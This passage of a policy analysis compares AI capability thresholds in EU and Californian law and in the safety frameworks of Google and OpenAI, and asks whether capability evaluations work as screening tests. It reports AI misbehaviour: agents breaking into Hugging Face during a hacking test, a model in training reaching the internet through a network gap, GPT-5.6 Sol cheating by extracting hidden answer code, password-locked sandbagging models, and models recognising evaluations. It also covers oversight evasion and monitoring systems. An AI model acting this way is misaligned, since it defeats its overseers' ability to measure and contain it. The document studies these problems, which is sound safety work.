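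The Commission can also designate a model below the presumption's threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, much as ATSDR keeps some chemicals on its list even though they passed the comparison. The Commission's guidelines (2025) use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and summarising the training data.

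In the United States the usual threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about training above that amount, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Llama 3.1 falls between the European and American thresholds.

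*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute as an initial filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, developers can measure compute before and during training, and outsiders can verify it. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also spares small developers and universities. But compute is only a crude proxy for danger, so Heim and Koessler think regulators should use it to select models for further scrutiny, and not as the only basis for deciding which protections those models need.

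European law mostly follows this division. Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider has to evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The mitigation depends on what the evaluation finds, whereas the duties to evaluate and report follow from training compute unless the provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. The security duty is an intervention, but it also applies before anyone has found a dangerous ability. This makes sense as interim protection because nobody can recall stolen weights.

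In California, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law expressly allows several tiers of thresholds.

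California lets each company choose those thresholds but can fine it up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. Virginia similarly turned a federal agency's advisory numbers for baby food into binding limits, but in California the regulated company writes the numbers. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI has kept its legal framework separate from the *Preparedness Framework*, which it uses for practices that can go beyond what the law requires, so its stricter promises are probably harder for the state to enforce.

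### Google's five kinds of threshold and test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, covers misuse of models for cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also covers AI that accelerates AI research, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

1. **Light checks.** Google produces many versions of each model and does not fully assess every one. When it finishes a round of post-training, the stage that refines a model's skills and behaviour, it compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed. It looks at features such as size and scores on general tests, and may run short versions of its specialised ones.
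2. **Early warning evaluations.** Google runs these specialised tests before it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier safety judgement. It can make an exception for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers.
3. **Alert thresholds.** These show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.
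4. **Critical Capability Levels.** At these levels, a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
5. **Tracked Capability Levels.** Google added these in April 2026 for abilities that could lead to "significant" but not severe harm.

The light checks and the alert thresholds are both screening steps. If a model improves markedly on the light check, Google runs a full assessment. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if it thinks them necessary, and draws up a response plan. Most plans apply safeguards, but if Google finds the risk acceptable and the critical level distant, it may raise the alert threshold instead.

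How far below the critical level an alert should be depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them:

alert threshold = critical level × 2^(−time between assessments / doubling time)

Suppose that a model would be dangerous if it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, that the length of task models can complete doubles every four months, and that full assessments are six months apart. The alert should then be set at 40 × 2^(−1.5), or about 14 hours. If the doubling time fell to three months, it should be set at 10 hours. These alerts are at 35% and 25% of the critical level, close to the level ICRP once recommended for radiation workers, which was 30% of a limit.

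Google says its alert thresholds come only "marginally" before the critical levels. In this illustration, such a small gap would leave too little time unless the light checks led to a new assessment within weeks. But Google says it may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if progress makes its safety buffer too small.

A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level requires intervention. Before releasing it, Google has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and support its claim to have done so with a safety case, a structured argument that others can assess. For the AI research levels, Google also has to do this before high-risk uses inside the company. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the weights. At the highest AI research level, a model could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

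None of these levels automatically stops training. Google can continue to develop a model that has reached one, provided it considers the weights secure enough. It may also accept weaker safeguards if competitors' models are equally capable and poorly protected, because releasing another would add little risk.

A model at a Tracked Capability Level may already be capable of significant harm, so reaching that level leads to a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. Alert thresholds also come below the critical levels, but reaching one is evidence that a model may soon be capable of severe harm. Tracked and critical levels are similar to the levels for sheltering and evacuation after a reactor accident, in that both require action and the lower one requires a milder measure.

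Google has set two tracked levels, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm. Stealth and situational awareness are a model's abilities to evade basic oversight and to work out the circumstances in which it is running. A model reaches the second level if Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control.

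*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomes the tracked levels because they bring in protections earlier. It says the main weakness of the CBRN pair is that the lower and upper levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins in practice. An assessor could therefore assign the same test results to either level.

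### What happened when Gemini models reached the alert threshold

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. According to its model card, the document that accompanies a release, Google responded by testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and released it.

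Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold again in November 2025. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's original set, which Google had designed for the skill level of an experienced security professional, but it completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution and released the model. The original set had become too easy to show how far the model was from the critical level, so Google's conclusion that the model had not reached that level depended on the newer challenges and on its analysis of real attacks. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in the policy archive ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and the safeguards stayed active.

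In these cases, the screening level worked as intended. Crossing it led to more testing and earlier precautions but did not by itself prevent a release. The cases also show that models can remain between the screening level and the action level for several generations. If every new model triggers the alert, the alert no longer distinguishes one model from the next, and Google needs another measure of how close each model is to the action level.

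Changing the evaluation method can change the result, as happened with the CBRN alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert. Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google then revised its framework to focus on the extra real-world harm a model would cause. Under the revised method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert, although it did better than Deep Think on one test of laboratory skills, planning how to clone DNA.

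Google had reasons to recalibrate the threshold. A model can answer biology questions correctly without enabling a novice to make a weapon, and outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved trained people some time but gave novices little help. Still, Google made the change itself, and it wanted to release the model. It kept its CBRN safeguards in place anyway, which made the change less risky.

### OpenAI's screening tests and two capability thresholds

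OpenAI uses two kinds of test that correspond closely to screening and follow-up. Before release, it runs automated tests called "scalable evaluations" on every model within the framework's scope. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and may involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

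The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that no further action is needed. If they are above, it may decide that the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive first. OpenAI's reason, given in its legal framework, is that some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has reached it.

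There are two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general instruction.

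A High model needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and its weights need strong protection during development. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover development. As of 2025, OpenAI had not specified these safeguards, so its framework required it to "halt further development" until it did. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

High and Critical are both action thresholds, and each has a lower indicative threshold that serves as its screening level. However, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This removes much of the middle zone between the screening and action levels, because OpenAI applies protections as soon as it is in doubt and can add them while it continues evaluating. In late 2025 OpenAI went further and began planning as though each new model could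 reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it first treated a released model as High in that area.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that might have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had decided the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It based this decision on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

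In July, shortly before the announcement, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already rebuilding the environments in which it trains and tests its models. The table shows what OpenAI restricted as the evidence about Astra accumulated.

| Date in 2026 | Finding or decision | Restrictions |
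|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | Pause on internal Astra work that falls short of new security controls; monitoring whenever Astra uses tools |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | Largest planned training run still on hold, along with many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | New safety requirements are in place | Largest run restarts; some smaller experiments still on hold |
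| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical | Advanced cyber abilities only for a small group of testers at first; monitoring of ordinary users' tasks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an interim monitoring system that watches a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the workload it monitors.

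OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on an automated test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It produced a web page that could take over the computer of anyone who opened it, and a way to give an ordinary user account full control.

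OpenAI's capability threshold leaves room for judgement because its definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI applied the stricter category instead of asking for more evidence, which was the safer choice because such flaws can do damage quickly.

OpenAI released Astra despite the designation, judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It cited tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also block users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. AFP reported that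 the release began on 3 September.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule in August. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but on 7 August it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, or that announcing the controls met the condition for continuing. The first argument fits poorly with its practice of treating a threshold as crossed when in doubt. The second may be right, but the 2025 framework doesn't define the Critical standard for safeguards, so outsiders can't check whether the new controls meet it.

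### New rules since Astra

OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before reaching Critical but did not do so in time, and on 18 August it was still promising to develop the framework further. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

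OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public. The move to a new stage triggers each review regardless of the model's test scores, so a model that scores deceptively low would still be reviewed. OpenAI also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, and held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

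An incident rather than a capability threshold caused OpenAI's broadest known stop of the autumn. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in the network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The failure was in the containment around the model, while the thresholds had covered what a model could do.

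OpenAI has also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would agree on shared capability levels and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first level would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggests placing models on the scale by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests.

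Perplexity would serve, much like compute, as an early, rough measure of how advanced a model is. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and the company's chief scientist accepts that they are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

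### Three designs with an explicit lower tier

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, includes "pre-hazard" thresholds in its template for company safety policies. These mark abilities that a model would probably acquire before becoming dangerous. For cyberattacks, one such threshold might be the ability to find flaws in simple programs, which a model would probably have well before it could break into a bank's computers.

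*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), from the research organisation Apollo Research, calls such abilities "precursory capabilities". It proposes breaking each dangerous ability into components and sorting them into zones by how close they are to a red line. Its lower tier, unlike Google's or OpenAI's, is meant to prompt a company that finds a precursor in its internal tests to tell a government AI safety institute before releasing the model. Security for that information would become stricter as models approached the red line, and institutes in different countries would share what they learned.

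This resembles California's notification level for drinking water, the lower of two limits, which requires notification when it is exceeded. It would give governments time to prepare and let them compare companies, which no single developer can do. It depends on companies reporting results that might delay their own products, and on institutes having staff who can interpret those results.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, sorts models into coloured zones divided by a yellow line and a red line. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone, where developers can release them routinely and keep monitoring them. Models between the two lines need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

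The laboratory calls the yellow line an early warning, but crossing it requires intervention, so it works as a mild action level. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, it placed none above a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. That result is now out of date because OpenAI has designated Astra Critical.

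### Who sets the thresholds and who checks

At Google, internal bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The GovAI commentary criticizes the company for not saying who can block a release or what happens when those bodies disagree. OpenAI is more specific. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject. The leaders therefore make the final choice between safety and an earlier release, subject to oversight by a board committee.

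It also matters who makes the recommendation. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, just before the Astra decisions. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outside checks on OpenAI have increased since then. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to models, training data or monitoring systems inside the company. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. These assessors can publish their findings, which makes a poor decision harder to hide, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. California's attorney general has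 also sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The table starts with thresholds that mainly trigger evaluation or disclosure and ends with those that trigger intervention.

| Threshold | Who sets it | What crossing it triggers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations, California | State law | Disclosure: release report, incident reports; a published framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | State officials, including the attorney general |
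| Precursory capability | Proposal from Apollo Research | Disclosure: tell a government institute | The institute |
| Pre-hazard threshold | METR's template, for companies to adopt | Warning that a hazardous ability may follow | Depends on the company |
| Indicative threshold | OpenAI | Evaluation: committee review, possibly a deep dive | Safety Advisory Group |
| Alert threshold | Google | Evaluation: closer assessment and a response plan, usually with safeguards | Google, with outside experts as needed |
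| 10²⁵ operations, EU | EU law | Both: notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, security, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | European Commission |
| Tracked Capability Level | Google | Intervention: risk assessment and proportionate safeguards | Google |
| Yellow line | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intervention: stronger safeguards, controlled release | The developer or tester |
| High | OpenAI | Intervention: safeguards before release, stronger security | OpenAI's leaders and board committee |
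| Critical Capability Level | Google | Intervention: safeguards and a safety case before release, stronger security | Google |
| Critical | OpenAI | Intervention: safeguards during development, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them | OpenAI's leaders and board committee |
| Red line | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intervention: suspend development, release or both | The developer or tester |

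## Can AI evaluations work as screening tests?

Google and OpenAI both use relatively cheap tests to decide which models need closer study. The argument for this evaluation tier has three premises:

1. Cheap tests flag nearly all dangerous models.
2. A better test exists for the models they flag.
3. Evaluators have time to run the better test before a model can do serious harm.

The first premise is plausible for soil because EPA deliberately overstates exposure and toxicity, so a dangerous garden is unlikely to pass. Capability tests, however, tend to underestimate what a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have lacked time, tools or a good prompt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that most use test results to decide whether a model has crossed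 a capability threshold. A false negative can therefore leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

### Larger budgets and better set-ups

Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. It includes the token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models much larger budgets than usual. Most of the team work at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right.

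| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

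The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. That does not explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. This rule is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It is more generous for biology, where a novice may not find out which of several answers was right until an experiment fails.

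Hacking is also the area where larger token budgets have revealed the most additional ability. AISI measures hacking ability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so tests that use a budget large enough for last year's models may understate what this year's can do.

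Evaluators can partly detect this problem by checking whether the score is still rising when the tokens run out. If it is, the result is only a lower bound. AISI found that the score was still rising when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model failed to complete one network, which represented industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. A later version of the model completed both of AISI's simulated networks.

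Thorough elicitation raises the cost of screening. AISI's main hacking suite has 71 tasks, and each model attempts each task five times. If every attempt used its full 50 million tokens, at an assumed price of $5 per million, testing one model would cost about $89,000. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it would cost about $4,400. The larger sum is still tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model, so cost alone is a poor reason for a developer to rely on the smaller budget.

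The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, gives two scores for Astra published on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. For the lower score, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. For the higher one, the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. The two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap, because the scores with both at maximum effort were 62.7% and 98.6%. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

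OpenAI had found a similar effect with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving Sol's reasoning and summarising its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

ARC Prize uses the plainer harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. A safety screen should instead use the strongest set-up that users or attackers are likely to have. With an alert threshold of 80%, Astra would pass with the plainer harness and trigger the alert with the other. Evaluators also need to keep the harness the same when they measure progress. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared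 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the plainer harness.

### Models that underperform or recognise a test

A larger budget does not help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) held a contest to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models. Two of them did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three performed normally but had distracting quirks, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

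Training was more useful for measuring ability than for identifying sandbaggers. Training on a single correct example of the task restored a sandbagger's full performance. But training also improved some normal models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The purpose of a screening programme is to find out what a model can do, which does not require that proof. Evaluators can train a copy of the model on a few examples, test it again and use the higher score.

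This remedy may work less well outside the experiment. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and they warn that a model that underperformed because of its own goals might be harder to correct. They also used tests with clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks do not have. But researchers can easily get a model to score low by asking it to. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for a particular lower score on a general-knowledge test. The models that were better at following instructions did this more readily.

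A model could sandbag selectively if it could tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would correctly pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best within each of three developers' model families. Because Li and colleagues asked directly, they treat these results as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests unprompted. They did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

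Studies disagree on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that one team changed how often a model acted covertly by adding or removing remarks about being tested in its written reasoning. Another team made similar changes to several openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. Reading a model's reasoning for mentions of tests is also an incomplete check, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models it examined.

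A model's recognising that it is being tested is a greater problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model can pass an honesty test by behaving well until the test ends, but it still has to solve a hacking task to get a high score. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. This was sensible because good behaviour during a test it recognised would have been weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

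### Training compute as a first screen

Poor performance on a test cannot hide how much computation was used to train a model, which is a good reason to use compute as a screen. However, screening by compute also produces false negatives. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes several in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind.

- **Reasoning training.** OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute, although o1 also spends longer on each answer. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could receive 10% more and still be just below the European threshold of 10²⁵.
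- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, a copy of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need only 1.5 × 10²⁴. Regulators typically count only the small model's own training.
- **Use after training.** Web search, programming tools and larger token budgets can all make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

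A compute threshold also flags some models that need little scrutiny. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to pre-train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. A company that uses a hundredth as much compute as the leaders, but increases it at the same rate, would reach their present level in about three years. Its model would then face the same duties as the leaders' models, even if several years of experience had shown that such models were harmless. Raising the threshold each year would spare such companies, but it would also exempt models that reach dangerous abilities with less compute because training methods have improved.

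Epoch AI still sees a case for keeping compute thresholds, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler, and expects the largest training runs to keep producing the most capable models. A regulator could require an evaluation when a model either exceeds a compute threshold or does well on a short capability test. The test could catch a strong distilled model that falls below the compute threshold, and the threshold would catch a large model that underperformed on the test.

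### When the follow-up test cannot decide

The second premise requires a follow-up test that can separate dangerous models from false alarms. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such a test can fail. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. As the table shows, the measured time horizon depended on how METR (2026) scored attempts that involved cheating.

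| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for comparing models, because a model should not get credit for work it didn't do. In screening, it may produce a false negative, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Finding a hidden answer can itself require hacking skill. Excluding the cheating attempts is no better, because doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

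METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. The highest estimate is more than 20 times as long as the lowest.

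Follow-up tests also become too easy, as Google's original hacking challenges did for Gemini 3 Pro. Once a model completes every task, evaluators know it can do the hardest one, but not how much more it can do. They then need new tasks, and the longest ones are the most expensive to write and to time with human experts. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

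For biological weapons, the most direct follow-up is a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled a method for making viruses from genetic material. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers off.

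A trial like this is closer to the real danger than a written test, because a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. But a trial takes too long to confirm the result for each new model. This one used models from mid-2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5.

Even a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. Suppose each group has 76 people and 20% of people succeed without AI. The trial would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 40%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting an increase to 30%. Detecting the smaller increase with 80% probability would take about 290 people in each group, all of whom would need laboratory space and supervision.

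Computer-based trials are easier to run because they need no laboratory, but they can't show whether people would succeed in one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a small sample of ten people without scientific backgrounds answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks.

Uplift trials are therefore better suited to calibrating written tests occasionally than to confirming each alert. If a laboratory trial found that a model with a certain written test score gave novices little help, evaluators could use that score to interpret results for similar models. They would need another trial if the way models give advice changed greatly, for example if models began guiding people through laboratory work by video.

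### How far below the action threshold an alert should be

The third premise is about time. The earlier calculation for a 40-hour hacking threshold allowed for growth between assessments, but not for tests that understate what a model can already do. If better elicitation could multiply the result by E, the developer must also divide the alert threshold by E. With A as the action threshold, *t* as the time between full assessments and *T* as the doubling time, this gives

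alert threshold = A / (E × 2^(*t*/*T*))

Suppose that ability doubles every four months, full assessments happen every three months, and better elicitation could double the result. Ability would grow by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, between assessments, so the alert threshold would be 1 / (1.7 × 2), or about 30%, of the action threshold. If the action threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours, the alert threshold would be about 12 hours. METR's lowest estimate for Sol would be just below the alert threshold, and its other two estimates would exceed the action threshold.

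The table shows how the alert threshold changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumptions | Alert threshold, as a share of the action threshold |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, assessments every 3 months, elicitation factor of 2 | 30% |
| Doubling every 8 months instead | 39% |
| Two extra months to put safeguards in place | 21% |
| Elicitation factor of 7 instead | 8% |

All of these changes are realistic. AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer who assumed 8 months when the true figure was 4 could find the next model 30% above the action threshold. The factor of 7 is how much the hacking horizon increased when AISI raised the token budget. Elicitation therefore affects the alert threshold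 more than the doubling time does, and the best way to avoid an extremely low threshold is to test with a large budget from the start.

In its first framework, from 2024, Google aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms and data, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google planned tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within one interval of a critical level. The three-month interval matches the example above. The compute interval could be much longer, since at Epoch AI's growth rate a sixfold increase in compute alone would take more than a year. Better algorithms would shorten that, but if ability doubled every four months, it would still increase eightfold in a year.

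The formula assumes steady growth, but a new model can easily improve faster than that. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the plainer harness. At the example's growth factor of 1.7, its successor, Astra, would have scored about 13%, but it scored 62.7%. ARC Prize calls this a "noticeable step-function change". In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind also intended to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. This helps if developers notice the jump before giving the model wide access.

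The formula also requires a ratio scale, one on which doubling means the same thing everywhere. Hours of work form such a scale, but test percentages do not, because a score of 50% multiplied by 1.7 twice would exceed 100%. Many capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known weapon, have no numerical scale, so 30% of that ability has no clear meaning.

Google avoided this problem in 2024 by defining its buffer in compute and time, which have ratio scales. It still had to judge how a model one interval away from being dangerous would score. Evaluators can also judge the next models directly. METR concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks, then checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was that kind of incremental improvement. This approach needs no formula, but it gives little protection if a new training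 method makes the next model very different.

Early alerts cannot prevent harm during the evaluation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test, so developers need to contain a model securely before they know how capable it is.

### Several tests, outside evaluators and treating doubt as a positive

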